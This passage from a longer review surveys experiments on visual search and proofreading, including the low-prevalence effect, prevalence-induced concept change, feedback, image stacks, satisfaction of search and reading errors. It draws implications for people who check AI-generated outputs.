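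Game records cannot show why players missed the rare items, because the researchers analysed games that people had already played and did not randomly assign which items were rare. Some rare items may have been harder to see. Players also had less practice with them, and someone who has seen an item only twice may fail to recognise it even when searching carefully. An experiment could separate the effect of rarity itself from the effect of less practice by giving everyone equal practice on all the items before making some of them rare.

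Signal detection theory is also hard to apply here. When a player wrongly reports a harmless object, there may be no way to tell which forbidden item the player mistook it for, so the false alarm cannot be assigned to any one item. Without a false alarm rate for each item, the researchers cannot separate sensitivity from criterion for individual items. The miss rates also come from people playing a game on their phones, so they are not estimates for airport screeners, who have training and much more at stake.

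### Widening the idea of a target

Some experiments have found the reverse of the low-prevalence effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed Harvard students 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. Half of the first 200 came from the blue end of the range. For some students, the share of blue dots then fell in steps to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw a constant share of blue dots did not make this shift.

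Levari and colleagues called this prevalence-induced concept change: people widen their idea of a target as clear examples become rare. Students still did this when they were told beforehand that blue dots would become less common, and when they were asked to judge the same dot the same way throughout. Offering a $10 bonus to the five most consistent students reduced the shift by about 30% on the researchers' statistical measure. A sudden drop in blue dots had about the same effect as a gradual one. When the researchers made blue dots more common, students narrowed their idea of blue.

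The effect occurred with faces as well as colours. When threatening faces became rare, students judged more of the ambiguous faces to be threats. In the last study, which is the closest to checking AI output, people read 240 proposals for scientific research and decided whether an ethics board should allow each one. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones. The effect can therefore occur when people judge text, at least when the question is one of degree.

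Unlike a search for tools, these tasks involve judgments with no objectively correct answer, such as whether a purplish dot is blue or a face is threatening. Levari and colleagues point out that, for this reason, they could not calculate sensitivity and criterion in the usual way. They measured only whether people's standards shifted. A person who rejects more borderline research proposals has changed standards, but has not necessarily made more mistakes.

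### Feedback

Most of the volunteers in the low-prevalence experiments got feedback on their answers, but Levari's students did not. Lyu and colleagues, who included Levari and Wolfe, tested whether this difference explains the opposite results. They had people judge coloured dots online, once with feedback after every dot and once without. In each round, half of the first 200 dots were from the blue half of the range, but only 10% of the next 400 were. The researchers analysed data from 51 people.

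When blue dots became rare, people called fewer dots blue if they had feedback and more if they didn't. Sensitivity stayed about the same in both rounds, so feedback mainly affected how readily people called a dot blue. A second experiment, in which 48 people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy, gave the same reversal among those who began without feedback.

Lyu and colleagues base their explanation on what people can observe about their own answers. People without feedback can still notice that they are saying "yes" less often than before. If they suspect they have become too strict, they will try to compensate by saying "yes" to more borderline cases. People with feedback see their errors, which are mostly false alarms when targets are rare.

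A reviewer who misses 16% of wrong outputs and wrongly flags 16% of correct ones makes about 80 errors of each kind in 1,000 outputs if half are wrong. If only 20 are wrong, the same reviewer makes about 3 misses and 157 false alarms. A reviewer told about so many false alarms would naturally flag less. *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (Schwark, Sandry and colleagues, 2012) suggests that people try to make the two kinds of error equally numerous. If this reviewer did so by raising the criterion for flagging an output, the signal detection formulas give about 12 errors of each kind, which would mean missing 60% of the wrong outputs.

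Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, extended the test to visual search. People looked for a letter T among Ls, in blocks where 80% or 20% of the displays contained one. The 106 people who received feedback missed more targets in the 20% blocks and spent less time on displays without a T. The 98 who received no feedback made more false alarms in the 20% blocks, but their misses and search times did not change reliably. The two groups came from separate experiments, and a prevalence of 20% is far from rare, so the same result may not hold at 1%.

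Several more realistic tasks partly fit this pattern. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards, identifying cancerous blood cells and matching unfamiliar faces, in which the low-prevalence effect appeared only when people received feedback. In the road-hazard and blood-cell tasks, withholding feedback removed the effect but did not reliably reverse it.

The results without feedback therefore vary more than a simple rule would suggest:

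| Experiment | Question | Change in prevalence | Result without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleck and Mitroff | Is there a tool? | 50% to 2% | Misses rose from 10% to 31% |
| Levari and colleagues | Is this dot blue? | 50% to 6% | People called more dots blue |
| Lyu and colleagues | Is this dot blue? | 50% to 10% | People called more dots blue |
| Cox | Is there a T? | 80% to 20% | Misses did not change reliably; false alarms rose |

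Fleck and Mitroff's result is hard to explain because their participants got no feedback and still missed many more tools when tools were rare. One possible reason is that the computer told them how common tools would be. If feedback works by teaching people that targets are rare, telling them so directly might have the same effect. But Levari and colleagues told some students that blue dots would become less common, and those students still widened their idea of blue.

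How clearly the target is defined may explain the difference. People agree on what a hammer is, so learning that hammers are rare gives them a reason to search less but no reason to count spoons as hammers. The boundary of "blue" is vague, so each person can shift it. Cox's results do not fit this explanation neatly, because a T is as well defined as a hammer and false alarms still rose. None of these experiments varied both how well people knew the prevalence and how clearly the task defined the target, so the explanation remains a guess.

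### Reviewers who seldom learn whether they were right

Much AI review involves both questions with definite answers, such as whether a cited court case exists, and questions of degree, such as whether a program is over-engineered. If the type of question matters in the way suggested above, reviewers without feedback could make both kinds of mistake as an AI system improves. They would stop looking hard for invented cases, which they almost never find, and begin to object to code they would have accepted a year earlier.

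The second mistake would make it hard to see whether the AI was improving. Suppose the share of wrong outputs falls from 10% to 2%, and a reviewer catches 80% of them throughout. Meanwhile, the reviewer's idea of what counts as an error widens, so false alarms rise from 3% of correct outputs to 10%. In every 1,000 outputs, the reviewer would report 107 errors before the improvement and 114 after it. A manager who tracked only the number of reports would conclude that the AI had become slightly worse, although it now makes a fifth as many errors. Levari and colleagues similarly argue that members of institutions that exist to reduce social problems may not recognise their own success.

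There is little evidence yet of which way real reviewers drift. The code reviewers Yu and colleagues followed approved more over time. They would have approved less if they had started counting more things as errors, but better code could also explain the increase.

Many reviewers also get some feedback, but they probably hear more about their false alarms than about the errors they missed. A programmer whose correct code is flagged is likely to complain the same day. A missed error may never surface, or may surface months later, when people may no longer connect it with the review. By Lyu and colleagues' explanation, this imbalance should make reviewers more reluctant to flag anything. That is an inference from experiments in which people learned about every error immediately. Lyu and colleagues say that the effects of delayed or incomplete feedback still need testing, and Caruso and colleagues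 could include only one publication in their analysis of feedback summarized after a block of trials.

Training could also affect how many errors reviewers miss. In the experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, some people did the round with feedback first, and by the end of it only 10% of the shapes were targets. When they began the next round, without feedback, half of the shapes were targets again, but these people kept the strict criterion they had just learned. A company could therefore be teaching its reviewers to miss errors if it trains them on a realistic mix of outputs, nearly all of them correct, and tells them the answer each time. Training on a mix with many more errors might have the opposite effect, if reviewers carry that criterion into the job.

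## Experiments on how images are shown

In most of the experiments described so far, people saw a whole display at once and decided when to move on. Radiologists now often scroll through a stack of thin slices instead, sometimes hundreds, and don't have time to look closely at every part of every slice. A stack holds more information than any one of its slices, but people miss small targets in it that they would easily find if shown the right slice.

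### Flat images and stacks

A standard mammogram compresses the whole depth of the breast into one image. Wolfe explains that strands of tissue at different depths can then seem to meet in a suspicious star shape. Digital breast tomosynthesis, a newer X-ray technique, produces a stack of slices that the radiologist can scroll through to see whether the strands really meet. According to *Mammography to tomosynthesis* (Adamo, Ericson and colleagues, 2018), radiologists who use tomosynthesis detect cancer more accurately and raise fewer false alarms, but they take longer over each patient.

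To see what a stack does to the search itself, Klein, Karmakar and colleagues (2024), in *Greater benefits of deep learning-based computer-aided detection systems for finding small signals*, had 16 students search simulated breast tissue, either in a single slice or in a stack of 64. On each trial the students looked for one of two targets, which was present half the time. One was a sphere 0.3 mm across, like a microcalcification, a speck of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer. The other was a lump about 7 mm across with blurred edges. The students could search for as long as they liked while a camera tracked their eyes. These are the results without any computer marks on the images:

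| Target and format | Missed | Missed without looking at it | Missed after looking at it | False alarms | Share of image examined | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, single slice | 20% | 6% | 15% | 19% | 58% | 14 s |
| Small, stack | 29% | 20% | 9% | 15% | 14% | 43 s |
| Large, single slice | 22% | 3% | 19% | 36% | 45% | 11 s |
| Large, stack | 26% | 7% | 19% | 29% | 11% | 32 s |

Students looking for the small target took three times as long in the stack as in the single slice, but examined only 14% of the stack's tissue. They never looked at about two-thirds of the small targets they missed in the stack, whereas they had looked at most of those they missed in the single slice.

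The size of the target matters because people see fine detail only near the point where they are looking. While scrolling, they can notice a large lump from the corner of the eye, but not a speck. Lago, Abbey and Eckstein (2020) tested recognising a target separately from finding it in *Foveated Model Observers for Visual Search in 3D Medical Images*. When a marker showed six students where in a stack the target would be, their accuracy was 32 percentage points higher for the small target than for the large one. That advantage disappeared when the students had to search the stack. Seven other students were better at detecting the large target in stacks of 100 slices than in single slices, but were much worse at detecting the small one. *Medical Image Quality Metrics for Foveated Model Observers* (2021) reports that people searching 100-slice stacks looked directly at the target in only 15%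 of trials.

*Convolutional Neural Network Model Observers Discount Signal-like Anatomical Structures During Search* (2024) describes a neural network that detected microcalcifications in stacks more accurately than it detected masses, while radiologists did the opposite. People also did worse with microcalcifications in stacks than in single slices, but the network did not. The stacks therefore contained the evidence people needed to find the microcalcifications.

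People also seem to overestimate how much of a stack they have searched, as observers did in *Under-exploration of Three-Dimensional Images Leads to Search Errors for Small Salient Targets*, by Lago, Jonnalagadda and colleagues. When told to search for longer, the observers missed 75% fewer small targets, with no increase in false alarms. Twelve radiologists who read realistic simulated breasts also missed many small targets in stacks, so medical training does not remove the problem.

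That result is much better than the one in the baggage experiment, where "speeding tickets" slowed people down but they still missed many weapons, possibly because people can stop searching while the image is still on the screen. A stack has many places that people haven't examined, and extra time helps only if they use it to look at them.

People can search carefully while examining only a small share of a stack, because peripheral vision helps them decide where to look. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* compares two studies in which observers searched CT scans for lung nodules. Observers covered 69% of the lung tissue in the first study and only 27% in the second, although the studies may have made different assumptions about how much a person sees at a glance. In the second study, the regions they examined still contained an average of 75% of the nodules. Low coverage is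 therefore more worrying when the targets are too small to notice in peripheral vision.

Radiologists also differ in how they scroll through a stack of images. Wolfe and his colleagues found that some readers of chest CT scans were "drillers", who kept their eyes on one area while scrolling through the full depth before moving to the next. Others were "scanners", who looked all over each slice before moving on. The data did not show which method was better. At least one manufacturer trains radiologists to drill through breast images, but *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* cites a study in which readers of these images scrolled quickly back and forth without keeping to one area.

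Scrolling through the long record of an AI agent's steps is similar in some ways to scrolling through a stack of images. A reviewer can spot a block of repeated error messages while scrolling, but has to read the specific line to notice a wrong digit in a file name. If the results for stacks carry over, a reviewer who has scrolled to the end will overestimate how much they have checked. However, none of these experiments used text, and readers of text can use its meaning to decide where to look.

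### Slices in the laboratory and mammograms in the clinic

These results do not show that an ordinary mammogram is better than a stack for finding microcalcifications. When a target was present, the flat image in Klein's and Lago's experiments was the slice through its centre. The viewer of a stack had to find that slice among 64 or 100, while the viewer of the flat image was shown it directly, an advantage no radiologist has. A real mammogram also has overlapping tissue, which the single slices largely avoid. Klein and colleagues chose slices so that the two formats would differ only in the search, which makes the experiment better controlled but less like the choice a hospital faces.

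The stack did better in at least one clinical comparison, even for small targets. AuntMinnieEurope's *Breast tomo proves value for detecting calcifications* (2015) reports that Paola Clauser, at the University of Udine, found tomosynthesis superior to digital mammography for detecting microcalcifications. This is compatible with the laboratory results, because a stack can make a speck easier to see by removing the tissue in front of it, but can also make it easier to scroll past.

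Radiologists often use both formats. *Synthesized Mammography* explains that a flat image gives an overview of the breast, makes it easier to compare the two sides, and can bring together calcifications that are spread over several slices. The catch rate can depend on how the flat image is made. In an early study with ten radiologists and 114 examinations, it was 83% when readers had an ordinary mammogram beside the stack and 77% when they had a flat image that prototype software had computed from the stack. All the readers who used the computed images missed 16 clusters of microcalcifications. A summary can therefore lose the small details that people are also likely to miss in the full material, and the same could happen when an AI system summarises its own long output for a reviewer.

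Larger targets are not always easier to find in a stack either. In *Lesion detection in digital breast tomosynthesis*, eleven readers viewed 1,600 simulated images in pairs and chose the one in each pair that contained a faint target. For round targets, the readers' scores correspond to picking the right image 79% of the time with single slices and 74% with tomosynthesis stacks. With images like those from a breast CT scanner, the figures were 87% and 72%. There was no such difference for capsule-shaped targets. Lago, Abbey and Eckstein had found that their large target was easier to find in stacks, so the benefit seems to depend on the target's shape and contrast as well as its size.

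Baggage screening is changing in a similar way, from flat X-rays to CT. By the same reasoning, a three-dimensional view should help a screener separate a knife from the laptop on top of it, but a small component that appears in only a few slices could be easier to miss. The breast experiments don't show how often that would happen, because baggage screening involves different images, targets and viewing tools.

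### When the machine sets the pace

Early stopping cannot explain all misses of rare targets. In *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect*, Hout and colleagues used rapid displays that gave people no chance to stop early, and people still missed targets more often when they were rare. Collins and Schmidt (2026), in *Long-term memory and visual working memory targets exhibit distinct sensitivity and criterion*, cite the same work for the finding that people can look straight at a rare target and fail to recognise it. Becker and colleagues reached the same conclusion about early stopping using shapes that drifted across a screen.

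Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, tested the prevalence effect with moving scenes. They cut dashboard videos into clips lasting a third of a second. The hazards included pedestrians, animals and cars braking suddenly, and each hazard clip ended just before the driver visibly reacted. Licensed drivers watched the clips online and pressed a key to say whether each contained a hazard. Hazards appeared in 220 of 440 clips in one session and in 20 of 500 in another.

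Each row of the table comes from a different group of 16 people:

| Feedback | Misses at 50% prevalence | Misses at 4% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| After every clip | 18% | 40% |
| After every clip, with a chance to correct the answer first | 18% | 34% |
| Only after a missed hazard | 16% | 26% |
| None after individual clips | 24% | 27% |

In the first group, false alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4% when hazards became rare. The criterion rose from 0.24 to 0.99, meaning people demanded more evidence before reporting a hazard, while sensitivity did not change significantly. People had a third of a second to look in both sessions, so viewing time doesn't explain the extra misses. Letting people correct their answers did not remove the effect, which suggests that few of the extra misses were accidental responses.

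When drivers got no feedback on individual clips, the rarity of hazards made no significant difference, even though the researchers had told them that hazards would be "relatively rare". This makes it less likely that what people had been told caused the misses in Fleck and Mitroff's study. But Fleck and Mitroff reminded people more often, and a tool is easier to define than a hazard.

In a final experiment, with feedback after every clip, 32 people missed 37% of hazards at 10% prevalence and 57% at 1%. Half of them had read a warning to look out for rare events because people often miss them, but it had no significant effect. Each person saw only five hazards at 1% prevalence, so a single miss changed that person's miss rate by 20 percentage points, and a modest benefit from the warning could have gone undetected.

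The clips were short because in a longer clip the driver might brake or swerve, and viewers could detect that instead of the hazard. The experiment therefore can't show how many hazards people would have caught with more time. But it suggests that someone watching an agent's actions go past could miss rare errors even if each error stayed on screen long enough to be recognised.

### Clutter and divided displays

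A machine can also control where people look. In *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream improves search*, Diaz, Becker and colleagues (2025) cut crowded "Where's Waldo?" pictures into 16 pieces and showed the pieces one after another in the centre of the screen, for 0.15 seconds each. The same people also saw whole pictures for 2.4 seconds each, the same total time. Waldo appeared in half of the pictures.

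Forty-four people found Waldo 65% of the time in the pieces and 50% of the time in whole pictures. False alarms were also more common with the pieces, at 17% compared with 10%. Sensitivity, averaged across people, rose from 1.05 to 1.40, so people were not merely saying yes more often.

The next experiment did not support the obvious explanation, that each piece had less clutter around it. Diaz and colleagues surrounded the pieces with a different crowded picture, and people found Waldo 67% of the time, compared with 68% when the background was empty. However, a red outline showed which part to search, and people knew that Waldo would never be outside it, so they may have found this clutter easier to ignore than clutter they had to search.

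Eye movements seem to matter more. When each piece appeared in its original position on the screen, people had to move their eyes to it, and they found Waldo only 51% of the time, compared with 68% in whole pictures and 78% with pieces in the centre. In another experiment, a cross appeared for a quarter of a second to show where the next piece would be. People then found Waldo 70% of the time, the same as with pieces in the centre, but false alarms were more common and the pauses made the sequence longer.

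Participants worked under severe time pressure. In a pilot study, 12 people who could search a whole image for as long as they liked took 4.2 seconds on average and found 88% of the targets. Giving people a few more seconds may therefore help more than cutting up the image. Cutting up the image also removes context. A radiologist who knows where disease usually appears, or a programmer who knows which function handles payments, can use the whole display to decide where to look first.

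Diaz and colleagues always put a target in half of the pictures, so they did not test whether the method helps when targets are rare. If the rates from the first Waldo experiment held at 1% prevalence, people would catch between one and two more targets in 1,000 pictures and raise about 60 more false alarms. But the rates might change. People tend to become too strict when targets are rare, so a display that makes them readier to say yes could be more useful then.

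Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, tested divided displays with rare targets and found that division did not solve the problem of missed targets. People searched for a T among Ls in displays split into two sets. In one experiment, the left or right half appeared first. Finer division might still help, since Kunar and colleagues used two parts and Diaz and colleagues used 16 or more. But there is no good evidence yet that dividing a display reduces misses of rare targets.

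Colour can create a different problem, which Wolfe illustrates with smoothly varying data shown in several colours. People tend to see the red and blue regions as separate objects, even if the boundary between them means nothing. A reviewer could make the same mistake with a screen that colours an AI's confidence scores green above 90% and red below, because 89% and 91% would look like different kinds of answer.

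Reviewers' preferences may not show which display works best. In a pilot study in Wolfe's laboratory, radiologists gave brain scans steadily lower ratings as the simulated radiation dose fell. Their ability to detect strokes did not fall steadily with the dose, and they performed well on some scans they had called unacceptable.

### Missing a second target

People who find one target in an image become more likely to miss another. Radiologists call this "satisfaction of search" because they originally thought that readers stopped looking once the first find had satisfied them.

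In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by hiding semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests. Each photograph had three versions: one with an easy face, one with a faint face and one with both. Different people saw different versions, so the researchers could compare how often people found the same faint face with and without an easy one. Sixty people recruited online missed 42% of the faint faces that appeared alone and 52% of those that appeared with an easy face. For 18 radiologists at a conference, the miss rates were 31% and 50%. Both groups found about 95% of the easy faces.

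The online participants also stopped searching sooner after finding a face. They searched for 16.5 seconds on average when they missed a faint face shown alone, but only 12.8 seconds when they found the easy face and missed the faint one. People who usually kept searching longer after finding an easy face tended to find more of the faint ones. This supports the original explanation, although people who search longer may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they look.

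Earlier studies often found no such shortening, perhaps because they measured the total time per image. Readers take time to examine and report a target, which can hide a shorter search of the rest of the image. Hollingworth and colleagues describe a study of chest CT scans in which the researchers added an easy-to-find nodule to half of the cases. Readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices with the nodule and 12 seconds less on the rest, so their total time barely changed.

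Time limits may make people stop looking sooner. In a 1995 study, radiologists had 30 seconds for each chest X-ray and spent less time on those with two abnormalities than on those with one. A similar study without a time limit had found no difference in reading time. Hollingworth and colleagues also asked people to average no more than 30 seconds per image. The radiologists used most of that time, and the limit may be one reason their effect was larger. The online participants finished well within the limit and still showed the effect, so the limit is unlikely to be the whole cause.

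Two other explanations have substantial support in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*. One is that people start looking for more of what they have just found. For example, Wolfe describes experiments in which finding a light-coloured T made people less likely to find a dark one. The other is that keeping the first target in mind leaves less attention for the second.

Readers who expect one kind of target can miss another, even before they have found anything. Wolfe and his colleagues inserted a picture of a gorilla into five slices of a chest CT scan and asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules, which are small, round and white. Only four reported the gorilla, which was large and black. A reviewer checking a draft for invented citations might similarly overlook a paragraph that contradicts the one before it.

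In AI review, satisfaction of search could be a problem when reviewers send work back for correction. A reviewer might notice a broken link in a medical summary and return it without seeing the wrong dose two lines below. The AI fixes the link, and the next version looks as though someone has already checked it. The forest experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because people were looking for faces and a medical summary contains many other clues.

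### Sensitivity, criterion and time

A change of format can alter the miss rate without changing how well people tell targets from harmless items. The values of $d'$ in the next table were calculated by applying the signal detection formulas to the average rates in three experiments, so they differ slightly from the average of each person's $d'$.

| Change of format | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity ($d'$) | Criterion ($c$) |
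|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small target, single slice to stack | 20% to 29% | 19% to 15% | 1.7 to 1.6 | 0.0 to 0.2 |
| Large target, single slice to stack | 22% to 26% | 36% to 29% | 1.1 to 1.2 | −0.2 to −0.1 |
| Waldo, whole picture to pieces, first test | 50% to 35% | 10% to 17% | 1.2 to 1.4 | 0.6 to 0.3 |
| Waldo, whole picture to pieces, second test | 32% to 22% | 7% to 13% | 2.0 to 1.9 | 0.5 to 0.2 |

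Cutting pictures into pieces clearly made people more willing to say yes. It may also have made them better at telling the pictures apart, but this is less certain because sensitivity rose in the first test and not in the second. The miss rate fell a lot in both tests, so a designer who looked only at that rate could not distinguish the two effects.

The stack in Klein's experiment also seems to have changed the criterion more than sensitivity, but participants may have left part of the stack unexamined. That can look like a stricter criterion, just as early quitting can. The eye tracking supports this explanation, since most of the extra misses were targets nobody had looked at.

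The paired-image test gives better evidence that a stack can reduce sensitivity. One image in each pair contained the target, so readers could not improve their scores by reporting targets more readily. They still did worse with stacks when the target was round.

Satisfaction of search is harder to classify. People clicked on empty places in 4.6% of the forest scenes with one face and 3.2% of those with two. This fits a shorter search, but both rates are too low to rule out a change in criterion. Search time is more informative, provided it excludes the time people spent reporting the first face.

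Total viewing time can be a misleading measure of care. Klein's students spent 43 seconds on a stack and 14 seconds on a single slice, but they missed more of the small targets in the stack. A company that judges reviewers by how long each AI output stays open would have rated their work on the stacks as more thorough.

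## Experiments on checking text and figures

Proofreading is the laboratory task closest to checking AI-written text, and many proofreading experiments compare reading on a screen with reading on paper.

### Screen and paper

In *Proof-reading texts on screen and paper* (Wright and Lickorish, 1983), two groups of 16 people checked four published texts of about 1,500 words each, half on paper and half on a 12-inch monitor. They were slower and slightly less accurate on the monitor. *What impacts success in proofreading* (Vitello, 2022), a review for Cambridge University Press & Assessment, reports that the readers missed about seven of 39 errors per text on paper and about eight on the monitor. The difference was statistically significant in only one of the two groups.

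Creed, Dennis and Newstead, whose 1987 experiments Vitello also covers, replaced some letters in texts with similar-looking ones and others with quite different ones, and added grammatical errors. In their second experiment, people found an average of 4.2 look-alike errors per text on paper and 3.6 on screen, but about five of the more obvious substitutions in both formats. Poor monitors could explain the gap in look-alike errors, since the screens showed light letters on a dark background and may have blurred similar shapes together. But people also found fewer grammatical errors on screen, about 3.9 compared with 4.8 on paper, which blurring doesn't explain as easily. Dividing the text into columns made no significant difference.

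The disadvantage of the screen sometimes grew with time. Wilkinson and Robinshaw (1987) had 24 people proofread for 50 minutes. In the first ten minutes, people missed about 25% of errors on screen and 22% on paper. In the last ten, they missed about 38% on screen and 25% on paper. However, in an experiment at IBM, 24 typists worked for six one-hour periods and the gap did not grow significantly. They missed 33% of errors on screen and 30% on paper.

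Vitello found 13 articles that compared paper and screen and reviewed 12 of them, which reported 26 experiments. Of the 25 experiments that measured accuracy, nine found paper significantly better in at least one comparison and 15 found no significant difference. The remaining experiment found the screen better, but only when compared with very poor print.

Only seven of the 26 experiments date from after 2000. In four of these, published together in 2016, groups of 62 to 79 people checked short stories on paper or on a modern laptop or tablet, and accuracy did not differ significantly in any of the four. The other three favoured paper, but they are weaker evidence. In one, students found 9.8 of 17 errors on paper and 7.8 on screen, but they marked the paper with a pen and the screen with a word processor's track-changes feature. In another, people found about 60% of errors on paper and 50%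 on a tablet, but they pointed at the text less on the tablet, which some found awkward to use. The third gave few details of its screen condition.

Vitello finds no conclusive evidence that screens are worse in general. That seems right for the display itself, but the tools for marking and pointing may matter. Someone who has to open a menu to comment on an AI's draft may check it differently from someone who marks it with a pen.

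### Reading past an error

Readers fail to notice the second "the" in "Amanda jumped off the the swing" more than half the time. *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions* (Huang and Staub, 2021) reviews experiments in which people read single sentences while a camera tracked their eyes. After some sentences, they had to say whether anything was wrong.

| Error | Example | Share noticed |
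|---|---|---|
| Repeated "the" | Amanda jumped off the the swing | 46% |
| Missing "the" | Amanda jumped off swing | 67% |
| Neighbouring words swapped | The boy on sat the school bus | About 86% |
| Repeated noun | Amanda jumped off the swing swing | About 90% |

Eye tracking has shown that readers look directly at most words, so Kenneth Goodman's 1967 claim that skilled readers sample a few words and guess the rest is mostly wrong. But people who looked directly at both copies of a repeated "the" noticed the repetition only 66% of the time. People also did not read especially fast when they missed an error, so neither skipping words nor daydreaming explains the misses.

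Huang and Staub favour an explanation in which readers weigh what they seem to see against what the writer probably meant. If $S_p$ is the sentence as the reader perceives it and $S_i$ is a sentence the writer may have intended, then by Bayes' rule

$$P(S_i\mid S_p)\propto P(S_p\mid S_i)\,P(S_i)$$

Here $P(S_i)$ is how likely the writer was to intend that sentence, and $P(S_p\mid S_i)$ is how likely that sentence was to end up looking as it does, through a slip by the writer or the reader. The same reasoning applies to working out what is on the page. Suppose that a text wrongly repeats "the" in one of every 10,000 places, and that a reader mistakenly sees a single "the" as two in one of every 100. When a reader seems to see "the the", the odds are then about 100 to 1 that the page has only one. Readers are less likely to see double with a longer word such as "swing". If they do so once in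 100,000 times, the odds are 10 to 1 that the repetition is real.

These invented numbers illustrate how prediction could produce a low-prevalence effect in text. If real repetitions became 100 times rarer, the odds for "swing" would reverse, and a sensible reader would start to overlook the repeated noun too.

Readers don't seem to notice they are making this correction. When they missed a repeated "the", their eyes moved as they did over a correct sentence, without extra pauses or looking back. Radiologists would call many of these misses recognition errors, so showing reviewers which passages they had skipped would not help catch them.

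Silent correction can also give the reader the wrong meaning. *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics* uses the sentence "The gift for the children are under the bed". The writer may have meant one gift and chosen the wrong verb, or meant several gifts and left off an "s". A reader who corrects the sentence without noticing picks one of these meanings and doesn't realize the other was possible.

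Reading slowly does not reliably help people catch errors. Adults who read more slowly noticed somewhat more errors of some kinds, but the correlations were weak. Children aged seven and eight read very slowly and often looked at both copies of a repeated "the", yet they reported an error only 18% of the time. They reported errors in correct sentences about as often, so they were not detecting the repetition.

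### Surface errors and errors of meaning

A reader can spot "trcak" without understanding the sentence around it, but has to understand the sentence to spot "trial" where the writer meant "trail". In *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability*, Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues (2014) tracked people's eyes as they read for meaning and then as they proofread. People normally spend longer on uncommon words and on words that are hard to predict from the context. Proofreading increased the extra time on uncommon words for both kinds of error, but increased the extra time on unpredictable words only when the errors were real words, like "trial".

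People therefore seem to adjust how they read to the errors they expect. A reviewer who has found that an AI's mistakes are mostly typing errors may pay less attention to whether its sentences make sense.

Some missed errors have more to do with vision than with prediction. In *The impact of font on typo detection* (Heffernan, Wolfe and Kosovicheva, 2025), nine people searched for typos in paragraphs of random words, which gave them no context to predict from. They were worst at noticing two swapped letters within a word. As with the faces in the forest photographs, finding one error can also make people more likely to miss another, and this happens when they search a list of words for typing errors.

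Readers can miss spelling errors more often than other kinds of error. In *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, people underlined errors that had occurred naturally in two texts. They found 54% of all errors, including 71% of those in sentence structure and 33% of those in spelling. The researchers warn against comparing the categories directly, because the errors also differed in other ways, including where they appeared in the text.

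Noticing an error is usually harder than fixing it. In *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, people missed 39% of the spelling, grammar and meaning errors in unmarked passages, but failed to correct only 7% when the researchers marked the errors. This is a good reason to want software that marks suspected errors, although real software also marks correct passages and misses some errors.

Errors in an AI's summary of a patient's record differ in how far the reader has to look to find them:

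| What the summary contains | What reveals the error |
|---|---|
| "The patient takes 5 mg dialy" | The word itself |
| "The patent takes 5 mg daily" | The rest of the sentence |
| 5 mg in one paragraph and 50 mg in another | The rest of the summary |
| 5 mg throughout, but the correct dose is 2 mg | The patient's record |

Most proofreading evidence is about errors like those in the top two rows. Almost all the experiments in Vitello's review planted misspellings, alone or with other errors. One used only errors of meaning, five per text, and another replaced words with rhyming ones, such as "fake" for "cake". The experiment with only errors of meaning was the one in which people did better on paper than on a tablet, so the evidence for modern screens is weaker for these errors.

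Fluent AI text has few spelling or grammar errors, so the bottom two rows matter more. The wrong dose in the last row is especially unlike the errors in the experiments, because the sentence makes sense as written. The reader sees nothing to correct and cannot find the error by reading the summary more carefully. Showing the record beside the summary could help, but a sharper screen or a better font could not.

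### Familiar text

In 1983 Levy found that, within a limited time, people caught more spelling errors in familiar passages than in unfamiliar ones. This was the opposite of what might be expected, since familiarity could make words easier to predict and errors harder to see. Goodman, for example, described a writer who rereads a paper many times and always misses the same misprints. *Proofreading familiar text* later reported experiments that removed a possible flaw in Levy's work and found that people caught errors both faster and more accurately in familiar text. Readers who already understand a passage may have more attention left for its spelling.

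People may be worse at checking text they wrote themselves, but the evidence is weak. In two eye-tracking experiments, students were not significantly worse at finding errors in their own writing than in other people's. When they had studied their own text until they knew it very well, their disadvantage was slight and not significant.

A second reading of the same draft may therefore be worthwhile, at least for catching misspellings. The effect of familiarity is less clear when a reviewer reads the hundredth AI report written to the same template, because the wording is familiar but the facts are new, whereas Levy's readers already knew the particular passages they were checking.

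### Reading aloud, listening and unusual type

Cushing and Bodner (2022), in *Reading Aloud Improves Proofreading (but Using Sans Forgetica Font Does Not)*, tried to make people read less automatically by having them read aloud or in Sans Forgetica, a deliberately hard-to-read typeface. Nebel (2022), in *When Revising, Read Out Loud*, describes their second experiment, in which each text had one to five errors of grammar or word choice that an ordinary spelling and grammar checker would probably miss. People caught far more of these errors when they read aloud than when they read silently or in Sans Forgetica.

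People did not notice the benefit of reading aloud. Both before and after the task, they said that it and silent reading would work equally well. Similarly, in several of the experiments Vitello reviewed, people preferred paper or reported more eyestrain on screen, although they were equally accurate on both.

People can correct errors without noticing even when they read aloud. Huang and Staub describe an experiment in which people read sentences containing "the the" aloud and failed to say both copies correctly more than 30% of the time. The failure rate was below 5% when the repeated word was "one".

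Text-to-speech software would read out both copies, but listeners make mistakes too. In experiments by Dilley and Pitt, people heard sentences such as "Jill got quite mad when she heard there are birds". They often missed the "are" when the rest of the sentence was slow compared with the words around "are", and often heard an "are" that the speaker had not said when the rest was fast. Listeners also miss errors that sound right, such as "their" for "there". Listening might work better as a second check than as a replacement for reading.

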